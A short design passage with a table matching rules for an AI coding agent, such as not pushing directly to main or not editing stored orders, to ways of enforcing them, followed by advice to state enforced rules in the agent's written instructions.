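| Requirement | Harm of one violation | Can a program recognise it? | Exceptions | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never push directly to main | Unreviewed code reaches customers | Yes, on the server | Rare emergencies | Branch protection, which a person can lift |
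| Never rewrite stored orders | Wrong accounts, hard to repair | Yes, in the database | Occasional corrections | An account for the agent that can't edit old orders |
| Run the style checker before finishing | Small | Yes | Almost none | A hook that runs it |
| Add no outside library without a good reason | Moderate | Only that there is a new library | Frequent | A fixed trigger, with a person or model as judge |
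| Explain the important trade-offs | Usually small | No | Frequent, since a small fix may have none | A line in the instruction file |

A requirement that software enforces should usually appear in the agent's written guidance too. For example, if a server blocks direct pushes to the main branch, an agent that learns this only when the server rejects its push may waste several attempts on other ways to push. If its instructions include "push to a separate branch and request a review", it can do that from the start.
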